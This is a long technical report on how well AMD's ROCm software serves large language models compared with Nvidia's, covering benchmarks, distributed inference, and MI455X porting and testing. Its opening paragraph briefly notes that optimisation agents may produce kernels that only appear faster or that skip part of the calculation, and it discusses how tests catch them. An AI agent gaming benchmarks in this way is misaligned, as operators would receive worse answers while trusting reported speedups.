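Hyperloom's whole-workload test is a strong defence against kernels that only appear faster, because such kernels won't make the server produce more tokens. It is weaker against kernels that skip part of the calculation, which do speed up the server but make its answers slightly worse. For MiniMax M3, AMD checked that the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had barely moved. That check would catch a badly broken kernel but might miss one that goes wrong only on very long prompts, so an operator whose customers send long documents would need to test for that separately.

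### Whether agents help AMD more than Nvidia

The best argument that agents help AMD more than Nvidia is that AMD's software has more room to improve. Suppose Nvidia's kernel for some operation reaches 80 percent of its chip's limit and AMD's reaches 40 percent. A perfect agent could make Nvidia's kernel 1.25 times as fast and AMD's 2.5 times as fast, which would close the gap. The results on AMD's simple HIP kernels and on rocPRIM are consistent with this, since agents gained most on code that people had optimized least. AMD's open compiler also helps, as Tillet found at OpenAI.

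This advantage shrinks as AMD catches up, and Nvidia's engineers can use the same agents. According to AMD's *GEAK*, the GEAK system runs on Claude Code, which anyone can buy access to. Agents have already beaten FlashInfer on Nvidia's chips, and Prakriya and colleagues cite another system, AVO, whose attention kernels outperformed Nvidia's cuDNN library. Agents also have far more public code to learn from for CUDA than for ROCm. Zeus Kerravala expects Nvidia to develop its own equivalent of ROCm.AI.

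Agents also need hardware. In the DeepSeek test, even a shortened benchmark took ten minutes, and a full run took 12 hours on four GPUs to tune one model for one kind of traffic. At that rate, tuning 14,000 models would occupy 1,000 GPUs for four weeks. AMD presumably used much shorter runs for most of them, but its engineers were already short of test machines before agents began using them. The problem is worst for new chips. The first public version of Hyperloom supported the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X, but not the MI455X.

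Agents are therefore likely to weaken CUDA's lead most in popular open models, where a PyTorch reference exists, the tests are good and many operators benefit from each fix. They will help less with specialised libraries that have few users and few tests, and they can't grant the certifications that commercial software needs. AMD's percentages don't measure how far agents have narrowed the gap with Nvidia, because they compare AMD's chips with the same chips running older or less tuned software, and a kernel that becomes twice as fast can still be slower than Nvidia's.

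## How well does ROCm serve large models?

ROCm now serves many large models well on a single server with eight GPUs. It is less dependable when an operator spreads one model over several servers, as the biggest AI services do.

Most of the evidence comes from SemiAnalysis's benchmark, InferenceX. It plots throughput (tokens per second handled by each GPU) against interactivity (tokens per second received by each user). Putting more users in a batch raises throughput, but each user waits longer for the next token. Each chip's results therefore form a curve, and a chip can lead at one level of interactivity and trail at another.

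### Short requests on one server

InferenceX's older tests send a model unrelated prompts of about 8,000 tokens and ask for about 1,000 tokens back. AMD's MI355X improved very quickly on them in the first half of 2026:

| Model | Number format and engine | Period | Change on the MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4-bit, vLLM | 1 to 26 March | 7.7 times the throughput, up to 15 times the interactivity |
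| Qwen3.5 397B | 8-bit, SGLang | 20 February to 19 May | Peak throughput up from about 1,300 to 6,400 tokens a second per GPU |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4-bit weights, SGLang | 25 April to 20 May | Throughput up from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per GPU |

The Kimi gain came largely from one fix to how vLLM chose AMD's attention kernel when it split the model over eight GPUs. Shan and colleagues reported a slightly larger improvement in interactivity, of up to 18 times. Even after the fix, the MI355X peaked at 2,687 tokens a second per GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. That was 67 percent of the 4,021 that Nvidia's B200 reached on one server. The two chips have similar arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth, so most of the remaining gap was probably due to software.

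The 110-fold DeepSeek gain is also large mainly because performance started so low. On the first day, each user received 2.4 tokens a second, slower than normal speech. According to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026), AMD's engineers then made 31 sets of improvements in a side branch of SGLang. Operators who used only the standard release had to wait for them.

Gains are smaller on software that already works. Shan and colleagues cite vLLM's own figures, which show that its latest work on AMD chips raised throughput to between 1.2 and 4.4 times its previous level. They also cite AMD's estimate that its AITER kernel library adds 8 to 20 percent on one server.

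By the summer, AMD's MI355X had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on some models. SemiAnalysis found that serving GLM-5 in 8-bit form on SGLang cost up to 40 percent less per token on the MI355X than on the B200, though AMD took 14 weeks after the model's launch to reach that result. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that the MI355X had caught up on MiniMax M3, using AMD's own serving engine, ATOM.

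Results labeled "4-bit" may use different formats. The MI355X supports MXFP4, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 preserves more accuracy by using blocks of 16 and a finer scaling factor. Publishers increasingly choose NVFP4 for their 4-bit models, which operators must convert to run on the MI355X and then test again for accuracy. The MI455X can run both formats.

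AMD entered the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, a benchmark in which entrants review one another's results. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* reports that AMD's multi-server systems passed one million tokens a second. But AMD didn't submit results for DeepSeek-R1, then the most advanced model in the suite. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that AMD said it would do so later.

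AMD kept that promise in the MLPerf round of 16 September. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* lists DeepSeek-R1 among five models that AMD and its partners entered, and says AMD ran another, gpt-oss-120b, across 72 MI355X GPUs. However, the weights of gpt-oss-120b take up only about 60 GB, so each GPU can hold a complete copy, and such a run can succeed without software that splits a model between servers. The vendors' scores are also hard to compare. In April, Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios, as The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) explains.

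### Separating prefill from decode

Long prompts delay other users when the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AMD's ATOM needs about 2.5 seconds to process 32,000 tokens of context. If the GPUs did this without interruption, every other user in the batch would receive no tokens during that time. Serving engines can split the prompt into chunks and generate tokens for other users in between, but then the new user waits longer and the others still notice a slowdown.

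jianyuh (2026), in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, says the leading labs therefore put the two phases on separate groups of GPUs. A request to such a disaggregated system goes through these steps:

1. A router picks a prefill server, preferably one that still holds the KV cache from earlier in the conversation.
2. The prefill server processes the new part of the prompt and adds the results to the KV cache.
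3. A transfer library copies the cache over the network into the memory of a decode server's GPUs.
4. The decode server adds the request to its batch and produces the answer token by token.
5. The system keeps the cache for the user's next message if it has room, sometimes by moving it to the server's ordinary memory.

Long prompts no longer interrupt other people's answers, and the operator can adjust the two groups separately. For example, a service that reads long documents and writes short summaries needs more prefill servers.

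The price is the transfer in step 3. For each token, DeepSeek-R1 stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. At one byte per number, that makes 576 × 61 = 35,136 bytes per token, or about 290 MB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. In a test that Shan and colleagues describe, two MI355X servers exchanged data at 341 gigabits a second over AMD's own network cards. The transfer therefore takes

290 million bytes × 8 bits ÷ 341 billion bits per second ≈ 0.007 seconds.

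A user who receives 50 tokens a second waits 20 milliseconds for each, so a 7-millisecond delay at the start hardly matters. With the same amount of cache per token, a 142,000-token prompt would have a delay of about 117 milliseconds, still much less than the time needed to process the prompt.

Real transfers can be far slower if the software organises them badly. When Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine served MiniMax M3, the prefill and decode servers divided the cache among their GPUs differently. This split each cache into thousands of small pieces, and the overhead of sending each one separately pushed the slowest one percent of transfers to 26.7 seconds. According to Quilici and colleagues, that figure fell to an eighth of a second after engineers combined the pieces into larger blocks, even though the amount of data stayed the same.

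The benefit of disaggregation on AMD's chips has varied a lot from model to model. Disaggregation gave DeepSeek-R1 two to three times the throughput of a single-server setup at the same interactivity. In LMSYS's *Win on TCO* (2026), the SGLang and AMD teams say this made the MI355X cost-competitive with the B200, and cheaper at some speeds. But Shan and colleagues found in July that many of AMD's other disaggregated setups were only slightly better than one server, or worse.

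### Spreading the experts over more GPUs

The sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model are called experts, and wide expert parallelism (WideEP) spreads them over many GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of its main layers and sends each token to eight of them. If 64 users per GPU are each waiting for their next token, the numbers work out as follows:

| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per GPU, in each layer | 32 | 4 |
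| Memory for expert weights per GPU, at one byte per weight | about 80 GB | about 10 GB |
| Users in the whole system | 512 | 4,096 |
| Tokens per expert, on average | 512 × 8 ÷ 256 = 16 | 4,096 × 8 ÷ 256 = 128 |

Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, since 32 × 16 and 4 × 128 both equal 512. But with 64 GPUs, each one reads an eighth as many expert weights from memory, and memory reads limit decode. Each GPU also has about 70 GB more room for KV cache, so it can serve more users or longer conversations. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the throughput per GPU from WideEP with DeepSeek-V3.2 on its GB200 NVL72, an older 72-GPU rack.

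WideEP also adds a lot of traffic between GPUs. Inside an Nvidia rack, 72 GPUs share fast direct links. AMD's MI355X has such links only to the other seven GPUs in its server, so wider setups must use the much slower network between servers.

Software can hide some of this delay by splitting the batch in two and computing one half while the other half's data is travelling. SGLang's roadmap for the first half of 2025 included this technique, called two-batch overlap, which can up to double throughput according to the project's documentation. SGLang did not support it with AMD's communication library until 20 February 2026. Within days, a maintainer complained that the change had broken the project's tests and asked AMD to withdraw and resubmit it.

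According to Shan and colleagues, the first open software to combine disaggregation with WideEP on Nvidia GPUs appeared in early 2024, and AMD's first public equivalent appeared in January 2026. For MiniMax M3, however, AMD had a disaggregated 4-bit setup ready on the day the model was released.

### Features that fail together

A large service needs disaggregation, WideEP, 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding at once. On AMD's chips, features that work separately have often failed in combination, which SemiAnalysis calls AMD's composability problem.

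The clearest failure involved DeepSeek-R1, which compresses its KV cache so heavily that GPUs can't divide it in the usual way. Each GPU would have to store a full copy, so operators use data-parallel attention (DP-attention), in which each GPU keeps the cache for its own share of the users and the GPUs work together only on the experts. Before March 2026, AMD's disaggregated setup scored above 95 percent on the GSM8K mathematics test without DP-attention but close to zero with it. AMD has since fixed the problem.

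Another fault was in an AITER kernel for 4-bit mixture-of-experts layers. The kernel summed partial results in memory it had not cleared, so old data could get into the total. With few simultaneous requests, the model still wrote fluent text, but its answers were wrong and its GSM8K score fell to zero. AMD patched the kernel in June.

A smaller error remained in the same setup, which combines SGLang, DeepSeek-R1 and AMD's communication library. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model scored about 80 percent, compared with about 94 percent at every other level SemiAnalysis tested. AMD blamed rounding problems that occur only at that batch size and declined to prioritize a fix. The bug was still open on 25 July, and none of the AMD repairs that Quilici and colleagues described a month later addresses it. Speed benchmarks count wrong tokens the same as right ones, so detecting the bug requires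 an accuracy test at 64 requests.

Combinations of features are hard to test because there are so many. Five optional features give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing each one on six models in two number formats brings the total to 384, and varying the batch size or number of servers adds more. Each test of a distributed setup also needs at least two servers, which AMD's engineers are short of.

By July, AMD had shown that larger combinations of serving techniques could work. SGLang's nightly tests on the MI355X covered DeepSeek V4 with disaggregation, DP-attention, expert parallelism over eight GPUs and a form of speculative decoding. Engineers had also run DeepSeek V4 and Kimi with experts spread over 16 GPUs, but they left out one Kimi setup after a GPU memory fault, and another worked only with a common speed-up switched off.

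Nvidia's software has similar bugs. In Quilici and colleagues' tests, a faulty kernel choice in TensorRT-LLM crashed five of seven runs. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is too large for one B200 server, so operators had to split its layers across servers. Until shortly before the August tests, vLLM could not combine that arrangement with speculative decoding, and this limitation left the B200 well behind the MI355X. The shared engines have also had serious bugs. When SGLang's prefill and decode servers divided the cache differently, the model recovered only 2 of 128 hidden facts in one long-prompt test, and all 128 after a repair. Nvidia's advantage is that its users met many of these problems earlier, when fewer people depended on the results.

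### MoRI, ATOM and NIXL

MoRI is AMD's communication library for distributed inference. Its two parts are MoRI-EP, which carries tokens to their experts and back, and MoRI-IO, which moves KV cache between servers. Both let a network card write directly into a GPU's memory on another server, without the processors copying the data.

Shan and colleagues consider MoRI a success, but five or six engineers in China do most of the work on it. The same engineers had planned three additions for the second half of 2026: a KV cache spread over GPU memory, ordinary memory and disks, a way to keep running when a GPU fails, and support for Helios. If two of them left, AMD's hardware budget couldn't quickly make up for the loss.

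ATOM often gives the best speeds on AMD's chips, but AMD designed it for single questions and answers and had to rebuild much of it for long conversations. In one test, ATOM found most of the stored text it could have reused but discarded it because it had already deleted a small piece of related data. AMD's fix raised the share of text reused from 5.6 percent to 96 percent.

Few large services use ATOM. According to Quilici and colleagues, most AI labs don't want it in production because it lacks too many features. The only exception they mention is a small advertising unit at Alibaba, and Alibaba's main Qwen team doesn't use it. AMD's chips can reach the speeds measured with ATOM, but most customers will get the speeds measured with vLLM and SGLang.

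ATOMesh is the router that decides which server handles each request. It works with the vLLM and SGLang engines as well as ATOM. AMD built it from SGLang's router and removed most of the features, including the ability to send a conversation to the server that already holds its cache. AMD had to restore that feature when it began tuning for long conversations.

At Nvidia's GTC conference in the spring, SemiAnalysis asked the maintainers of Nvidia's NIXL library whether they would accept AMD's changes. The maintainers had already accepted code for Amazon's Trainium chips, and they agreed. The code they merged in June supports the MI300 and MI350 series, and the 341-gigabit transfer came from a follow-up change to that code. AMD has since moved everything from RIXL, its separate copy of the library, into NIXL, and Nvidia has also begun to accept AMD's patches to its serving platform, Dynamo.

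Mooncake, another widely used transfer library, had more basic gaps in its AMD support. It could not register AMD GPU memory for direct network transfers, so data had to pass through the server's ordinary memory first. AMD users also had to build the library from source, while Nvidia users could install a finished package. Developers have now written fixes for both problems.

### Long coding sessions

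In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a more realistic test, AgentX, to InferenceX. It replays 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used AI coding agents. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Nearly all of each prompt repeats earlier parts of the session, so a good system reuses stored results and processes only what is new. Performance on the test therefore depends on routers, cache storage and transfers as well as kernels.

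The results for AMD's MI355X were very uneven:

| Model | AMD's engine | Result in August |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang | Level with the B200 on vLLM per dollar until 21 August, then behind |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM | Better per dollar than the GB300 NVL72 rack on vLLM when requests take 40 to 60 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM | Better per dollar than the GB300 NVL72 over part of the range |
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang | Nvidia up to 5 times more cost-efficient at 150 tokens a second per user |
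| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang | Nvidia more than 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user |
| MiniMax M3 | All tested | Nvidia far ahead |

MiniMax M3 is the most revealing case, because the MI355X had matched the B200 on it only a month before with short, unrelated prompts. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding engineers only for that kind of test. AMD's results also suffered badly from a missing function in ROCm. When GPU memory is full, an engine can move KV cache to the server's ordinary memory and fetch it back later. ATOM reloads 32,000 tokens this way in about 0.32 seconds, whereas recomputing them takes 2.5 seconds. Before version 7.14, ROCm had no function for copying many pieces of memory in one batch, so vLLM had to copy them one after another. Above 20 simultaneous sessions, all of Nvidia's best MiniMax setups moved cache to ordinary memory, and none of AMD's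 did.

vLLM on AMD's chips also lacked context parallelism, which divides one long conversation among several GPUs. During prefill, each GPU processes part of the prompt, and during decode, each reads part of the cache. ATOM does support it, and in AMD's tests it cut the average wait for the first token by 35 to 43 percent.

Kimi K3 was partly a success for AMD's hardware, because the model fits on one MI355X server. In the model's first week, though, the standard vLLM release could run it on AMD's chips only with short prompts and was unusable for long sessions.

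These rankings can change within days. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes how improvements to vLLM by Nvidia and the software company Inferact moved the B200 ahead on that model in a single week. For GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, an undated live page, shows the GB200 rack leading the MI355X by only 20 percent at 128 tokens a second per user and 47 percent at 176. Another version of that comparison puts the MI355X's cost at more than three times that of a GB300 rack at 104 tokens a second. Because results for one model can differ this much, a buyer needs to know the exact rack, engine, software version and speed behind any figure.

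Results also depend on who tuned the system. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs its own benchmark of coding agents. For its first DeepSeek V4 Pro results, Nvidia submitted the settings for its B300 and GB300 systems, while the testers worked out the settings for AMD's MI355X themselves. The comparison therefore partly measures how much effort each vendor put into the benchmark. However, customers may well face the same difference if Nvidia publishes good settings sooner.

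### Where Nvidia's advantage lies

Shan and colleagues argued in July that Nvidia's advantage had moved from individual kernels to distributed inference. Later results for DeepSeek V4 Pro support that argument. Nvidia's most competitive setups used disaggregation, and its GB300 rack spread the experts over 32 GPUs during decode. AMD's disaggregated setup did slightly better than a single server at high throughput but worse when users wanted fast answers, and the wait for the first token rose sharply.

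The results for MiniMax M3 fit the argument less well. Nvidia's best setup used only two B300 GPUs for each copy of the model, and its ordinary servers gave more throughput per dollar than its racks. None of the best setups spread the experts across GPUs during decode. AMD lost heavily on this model because its software handled long sessions badly, even on one server. Nvidia's lead therefore extends beyond disaggregation and WideEP to storing, finding and reusing the data from long conversations.

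Part of the gap between the MI355X and Nvidia's racks also comes from hardware. In March, SemiAnalysis found the MI355X 4.7 to 5.3 times slower than the GB200 NVL72 on Kimi K2.5, but most of the AMD setups used at most eight GPUs. Software can't give the MI355X the fast links that connect all 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack. AMD's Helios rack can connect 72 MI455X GPUs this way, with 14,400 gigabits a second per GPU, 36 times the speed of the 400-gigabit network cards AMD uses with its older chips. Helios will remove this hardware disadvantage, but in July AMD's software for the MI455X did not yet support WideEP.

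This advantage differs from CUDA lock-in because operators can use NIXL, Mooncake and the shared serving engines without writing any CUDA. If AMD brings ATOM's speed to vLLM and SGLang, and keeps doing so for each new model, it can catch up without persuading customers to rewrite anything. But Nvidia's engineers are improving the same engines, often in the same week as AMD's.

Nobody appears to have published measured inference results for the MI455X. The throughput figures AMD gave for Helios in July are estimates, as are the Vera Rubin figures it compared them with. Nvidia has since submitted Vera Rubin to MLPerf, and in September's round the new rack delivered up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 NVL72, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

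## Is the software for the MI455X ready and tested?

AMD's public software for the MI455X was usable in parts but incomplete in November 2026. AMD had written and fixed a lot of code for the chip but still did not list it as supported hardware for vLLM or SGLang. Five large customers already had Helios racks online, so they were using either private software or public software that AMD did not yet officially support.

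### Why the MI455X needs new code

Machine code for the MI355X doesn't run on the MI455X, so AMD has to recompile everything. For much ordinary code that is enough. The fastest kernels also need redesigning, because programmers built them around features that AMD has changed:

| | MI355X (gfx950) | MI455X (gfx1250) |
|---|---|---|
| Threads in a group | 64 | 32 |
| Matrix instructions | MFMA | WMMA |
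| Registers per thread | 512, half of them only for the matrix circuits | 1,024, for any use |
| Fast memory per processing unit | 160 KB | 320 KB |
| Unit for copying whole tiles | Limited version | Tensor Data Mover |
| 4-bit formats | MXFP4 | MXFP4 and NVFP4 |

Most of these details appear in Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves*, which found them in AMD's additions to the open LLVM compiler a few days before the July event.

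A sum across threads shows what the smaller groups mean for a programmer. Suppose 64 threads each hold one number, v, and the kernel needs the total. Threads in the same group can read each other's registers, so a kernel for the MI355X can add the numbers in six rounds:

```
for (int step = 32; step > 0; step /= 2)
    v += __shfl_down(v, step);
```

`__shfl_down` fetches the number from the thread `step` places ahead. In the first round, thread 0 adds thread 32's number, thread 1 adds thread 33's, and so on. After the rounds with steps of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, thread 0 holds the total of all 64.

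This code compiles for the MI455X without an error but can give the wrong answer. Thread 0 can't reach threads 32 to 63, which now belong to another group. When the target thread is outside the group, the function returns the caller's own number. The first round therefore doubles every number, and the other five rounds add up only the first 32 results. If the threads hold the numbers 0 to 63, thread 0 gets 2 × 496 = 992 instead of 2,016. A test in which every thread holds a 1 would miss the bug, because thread 0 would get 2 × 32 = 64, the correct total.

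A correct version adds up each group separately and combines the two results in the fast memory that both groups share:

```
__shared__ float part[2];
for (int step = 16; step > 0; step /= 2)
    v += __shfl_down(v, step);
if (threadIdx.x % 32 == 0) part[threadIdx.x / 32] = v;
__syncthreads();
float total = part[0] + part[1];
```

The new version has to write to fast memory, pause while the groups wait for each other, and then do two reads. If a kernel does this thousands of times, a programmer may prefer to rearrange the work so that each group needs only its own 32 numbers.

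In October, AMD fixed 8-bit matrix kernels in its own libraries that returned wrong results on the MI455X. Some of these kernels were for mixture-of-experts models. One of the two causes was "a hardcoded wave size". "Wave" is AMD's name for a group of threads.

Matrix kernels need more changes than a sum does. On both chips, one instruction can multiply a 16-by-32 tile of 16-bit numbers by a 32-by-16 tile. Each tile contains 512 numbers, and each thread holds eight of them on the MI355X but 16 on the MI455X. The programmer has to change which numbers each thread loads and every later step that relies on that arrangement.

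The Tensor Data Mover needs only a short description of a tile's size and position to copy the tile straight into fast memory while the threads do arithmetic. It can also deliver the same tile to several blocks of threads. In many older kernels, each thread instead loads part of the tile into its registers and then writes it to fast memory. To benefit from the new unit, a kernel has to request each tile early and wait for it at the right moment.

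AMD's chips count unfinished memory operations, and a kernel written in assembly language waits until the right counter has fallen far enough. Chips and Cheese found that the MI455X has more counters than AMD's earlier data-center GPUs, including a separate one for the Tensor Data Mover, so programmers have to redo the waits in hand-written assembly. A kernel with a missing wait may read a number before it arrives, but only occasionally, which makes the bug hard to find.

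Support for NVFP4 is an advantage, but it still requires new kernels. NVFP4's finer scaling factors matter because a 4-bit number, apart from its sign, can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Suppose the largest number in a block is 10. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as factors. With a factor of 2, the chip would need to store 5, which isn't available, so it stores 4 or 6, which represent 8 or 12. NVFP4 allows a factor of 1.625, so the chip can store 6, which represents 9.75. By July, according to Shan and colleagues, AMD had added an NVFP4 matrix kernel for the MI455X to its AITER library, along with the code that selects it.

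AMD can use the kernels for its recent Radeon graphics cards as a model for some of the work, because those cards can also run threads in groups of 32 and use WMMA instructions. But a program on those cards can use only 64 KB of fast memory, a fifth of what the MI455X offers, and their basic 16-bit matrix instruction does half as much work. A Radeon kernel recompiled without other changes would therefore leave much of the MI455X's capacity unused.

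Nvidia has less code to rewrite this year than AMD. Shan and colleagues describe the instruction set of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs as very similar to Blackwell's, so fast Blackwell kernels should be a good starting point for Rubin. AMD must write a second set of kernels for the MI455X, keep improving those for the MI355X and test changes on both. AMD's 2027 GPUs should need much less work if they keep the new design.

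### What was public in July

AMD had begun work at every level of the software by the time of its July event. The table draws on the public code that Shan and colleagues examined:

| Software | Available for the MI455X in late July | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Code for building PyTorch for the chip | Tests on the chip, and several fast matrix and attention kernels |
| AITER and FlyDSL | 4-bit matrix kernels, attention kernels and use of the Tensor Data Mover | A finished kernel for experts spread over many GPUs |
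| MoRI | KV cache transfer, which doesn't depend on the type of GPU, and new expert-communication code for groups of 32 | A link between the new expert code and SGLang |
| SGLang | A package built every night | Any test of whether the package worked |
| vLLM | Four models, on a simulator and early chips | Stable results, and MoRI |
| ATOM | KV cache transfer for DeepSeek V4 and support for Helios's internal links | Expert parallelism, and a full test on the MI455X itself |

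Kernel development was progressing fastest. Since the spring, developers had proposed well over a hundred MI455X changes to AITER and FlyDSL, though they closed about a quarter of them without merging. The most important unfinished kernel combined several steps of a mixture-of-experts layer: sending tokens to experts on other GPUs, multiplying the matrices and collecting the results. AMD had tuned it for DeepSeek V4's 384 experts and checked it only with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs.

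The main difficulty was getting the software components to work together. SGLang's nightly package contained a version of MoRI from June, before MoRI supported the MI455X. The newer MoRI had the necessary code, but in a part that SGLang didn't yet call. In vLLM, AMD's engineers had tuned the gpt-oss model to match ATOM's speed and then withdrawn the change "until AITER is ready". They had also removed MoRI from vLLM's MI455X build.

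PyTorch had similar trouble. The project accepted the basic MI455X code, reverted it a day later and accepted it again a week after that. AMD copied the code into its own version of PyTorch in mid-July, but the code had no effect in any package that users could install at the time.

A skilled team could therefore have run some models on a few MI455X GPUs with public code in July, but not with the features that justify buying a whole rack. The public setups for DeepSeek V4 and DeepSeek-R1 used neither disaggregation nor WideEP.

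### What AMD has released since

AMD has published three ROCm versions since the July event, and the November one still doesn't list the MI455X as supported. In AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026), the newest data-center GPUs are those of the MI350 series. The release notes for the same version, which AMD published on 18 November, are more detailed:

| Part of ROCm 10.2.0 | Stated support for the MI455X |
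|---|---|
| vLLM 0.32, SGLang 0.5.21 and JAX 0.11.2 | Missing from the list of supported chips |
| PyTorch 2.15.0 on Linux | No chips named |
| rocSHMEM 3.8.0 | Missing from the list of supported chips |
| Matching firmware and driver versions | None given for this chip |
| hipBLASLt, MIOpen, RCCL and Composable Kernel | Support stated for AMD's data-center GPUs in general, with new MI455X code |

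For each chip on its support lists, AMD has validated a set of software versions together. The lists don't include the MI455X, even as a preview, the label AMD uses for unfinished features elsewhere in ROCm. AMD says unlisted GPUs may still work with its nightly builds. AITER, MoRI and ATOM have their own code repositories and releases, so the ROCm notes don't show how much each has progressed since July.

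AMD's libraries for the MI455X advanced between July and November. In July, PyTorch left out Composable Kernel's matrix code for the chip, among other parts. In October, AMD added kernels that PyTorch's compiler can use for matrix multiplication and convolution on the chip. In November, AMD extended hipBLASLt to more number formats on the MI455X and rewrote part of the attention code to use the Tensor Data Mover.

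AMD has also begun tuning communication for whole racks. Its RCCL library chooses a communication method by message size, and the November version adjusts the size thresholds as the number of MI455X GPUs grows. For ReduceScatter, which adds up data from every GPU and gives each one a share of the result, RCCL uses the method that starts fastest for messages of up to 256 KiB times the number of GPUs, or 2 MiB with eight GPUs and 18 MiB with a full rack of 72.

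Some of the new settings apply to groups of 32 or more GPUs that RCCL treats as a single machine. A Helios tray contains four GPUs, so such a group presumably spans at least eight trays. AMD also stopped RCCL from automatically using one copying method on the MI455X because it was slower than the method it had replaced. These changes suggest that AMD's engineers are now measuring performance on real racks, not just getting programs to start.

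rocSHMEM, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's NVSHMEM, is a more serious omission from the lists. MoRI contains its own code for sending tokens to experts, so an operator may not need rocSHMEM, but a developer who is moving a kernel from NVSHMEM would normally reach for it first.

The MI455X code is new, as AMD's bug fixes show. Composable Kernel's October changes include five fixes for wrong or inaccurate results on the chip. One fault was intermittent because a kernel read fast memory in the wrong order. AMD also switched off a group of convolution kernels that could cause memory faults. In November it fixed several hipBLASLt crashes and hangs on the MI455X, some in kernels that used the Tensor Data Mover or that shared data between blocks of threads.

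Such bugs are normal with a new instruction set, and AMD's published list of them shows that somebody is testing the kernels. The wrong results are more worrying than the crashes, because operators will notice a crash, but a slightly wrong matrix kernel may only make a model's answers a little worse.

AMD has also improved the tools for running a rack. In October, its monitoring program, AMD SMI, began showing a tray's type and how many GPUs it holds. In November, it began reporting failed links inside the rack alongside GPU errors. This should help operators find faults in the unreliable backplane that SemiAnalysis described in July.

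### Tests that can stop a bad change

Hundreds of people change vLLM and SGLang, and most of them don't work for AMD. A programmer who speeds up the scheduler on an Nvidia GPU can easily break something on an AMD one. Projects guard against this with continuous integration (CI), which runs automatic tests on proposed changes. There are several ways to use the results:

- A gating test must pass before anyone can merge the change.
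- A non-gating test reports a failure, but the maintainers can merge the change anyway.
- A nightly test runs once a day on the code that the project has already merged.

The programmer who caused a problem has to fix it if a gating test finds it, but if one of the other two tests does, AMD's engineers often have to look for the cause later, among dozens of other people's changes. By then, users may already be downloading the faulty software.

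The pass rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose vLLM has 100 groups of gating tests on Nvidia GPUs. AMD runs 60 of those groups on its own GPUs, where 57 pass and 20 of the 60 are gating. AMD's pass rate is 95 percent, but its gating parity, the share of Nvidia's gating groups that also gate on AMD, is 20 percent. A change that breaks any of the other 80 groups on AMD can still be merged. AMD could also raise its pass rate by dropping the tests that fail most often.

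AMD aimed to reach at least 90 percent gating parity on vLLM by its July event. Shan and colleagues report that in June the project added AMD versions of eight major test groups and made them gating. These tests covered areas including the attention code, the core engine, the accuracy of small models and three kinds of speculative decoding. In July, another change fixed unreliable tests so that they could become gating again.

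Then AMD's managers moved some of the vLLM team's machines elsewhere, and progress "massively regressed" in the week of the event. Shan and colleagues don't give the percentage before or after. They say AMD's SGLang team was working faster than the vLLM team because it had better tools and steadier access to GPUs.

Gating tests need dependable machines more than other tests do. If a server goes offline during a non-gating test, AMD loses one result, but during a gating test, no one can merge anything until the server returns, and the project's maintainers may reasonably turn the test off. AMD therefore can't reach 90 percent by lending vLLM whatever GPUs are free.

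The gap was widest on Kubernetes, the software that many operators use to start programs, restart them and spread them over servers. AMD is a founding partner of llm-d, an open-source project for running distributed inference on Kubernetes. The project's nightly tests covered Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network card but not AMD's Pollara card, so AMD had 0 percent parity with Nvidia. AMD had planned to catch up by the July event but missed the date because it lacked test machines.

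Zero parity means that automated tests wouldn't catch it if Pollara cards stopped working with llm-d, not that the cards fail now. Helios also uses a newer AMD card, Vulcano, so even complete tests of Pollara would leave part of the new rack's network untested.

AMD had wanted public nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by the July event, but it missed that date too. Shan and colleagues heard that the new target was October, although AMD was trying to start in August or September. The November support lists don't show whether AMD met either target, because a project can test a chip every night for months before AMD declares the chip supported. Even if AMD did, nightly tests are only a first step towards gating tests.

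### What TheRock changed

AMD's new build system, TheRock, tests ROCm's compiler, libraries and framework packages together before a release. Without such testing, a change to a math library might pass the library's own tests but still break PyTorch, and AMD might not notice until late. AMD says outsiders can now see the test results.

The move also ended a confusing period for users. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.13.0 release notes* (2026) explain that AMD ran two series of releases in parallel, the production versions 7.0 to 7.2 and previews built with TheRock, which started with 7.9. A fix in one series wasn't necessarily in the other. Since version 7.14 there has been only one series.

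The biggest benefit of ROCm being open, for the MI455X, is that developers can follow AMD's changes for the chip and try a nightly build without waiting for the next six-weekly release. AMD also publishes versions of ROCm that check for memory errors, which should help outsiders find the kinds of faults AMD has been fixing on this chip.

AMD also claims that when it adds a feature for one family of GPUs, the same process builds and checks it for the others, with no separate porting project. That may be true of code that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as a command-line tool. But the MI455X's matrix and attention kernels have clearly needed a large porting project, because no build system can turn code for groups of 64 threads into good code for groups of 32.

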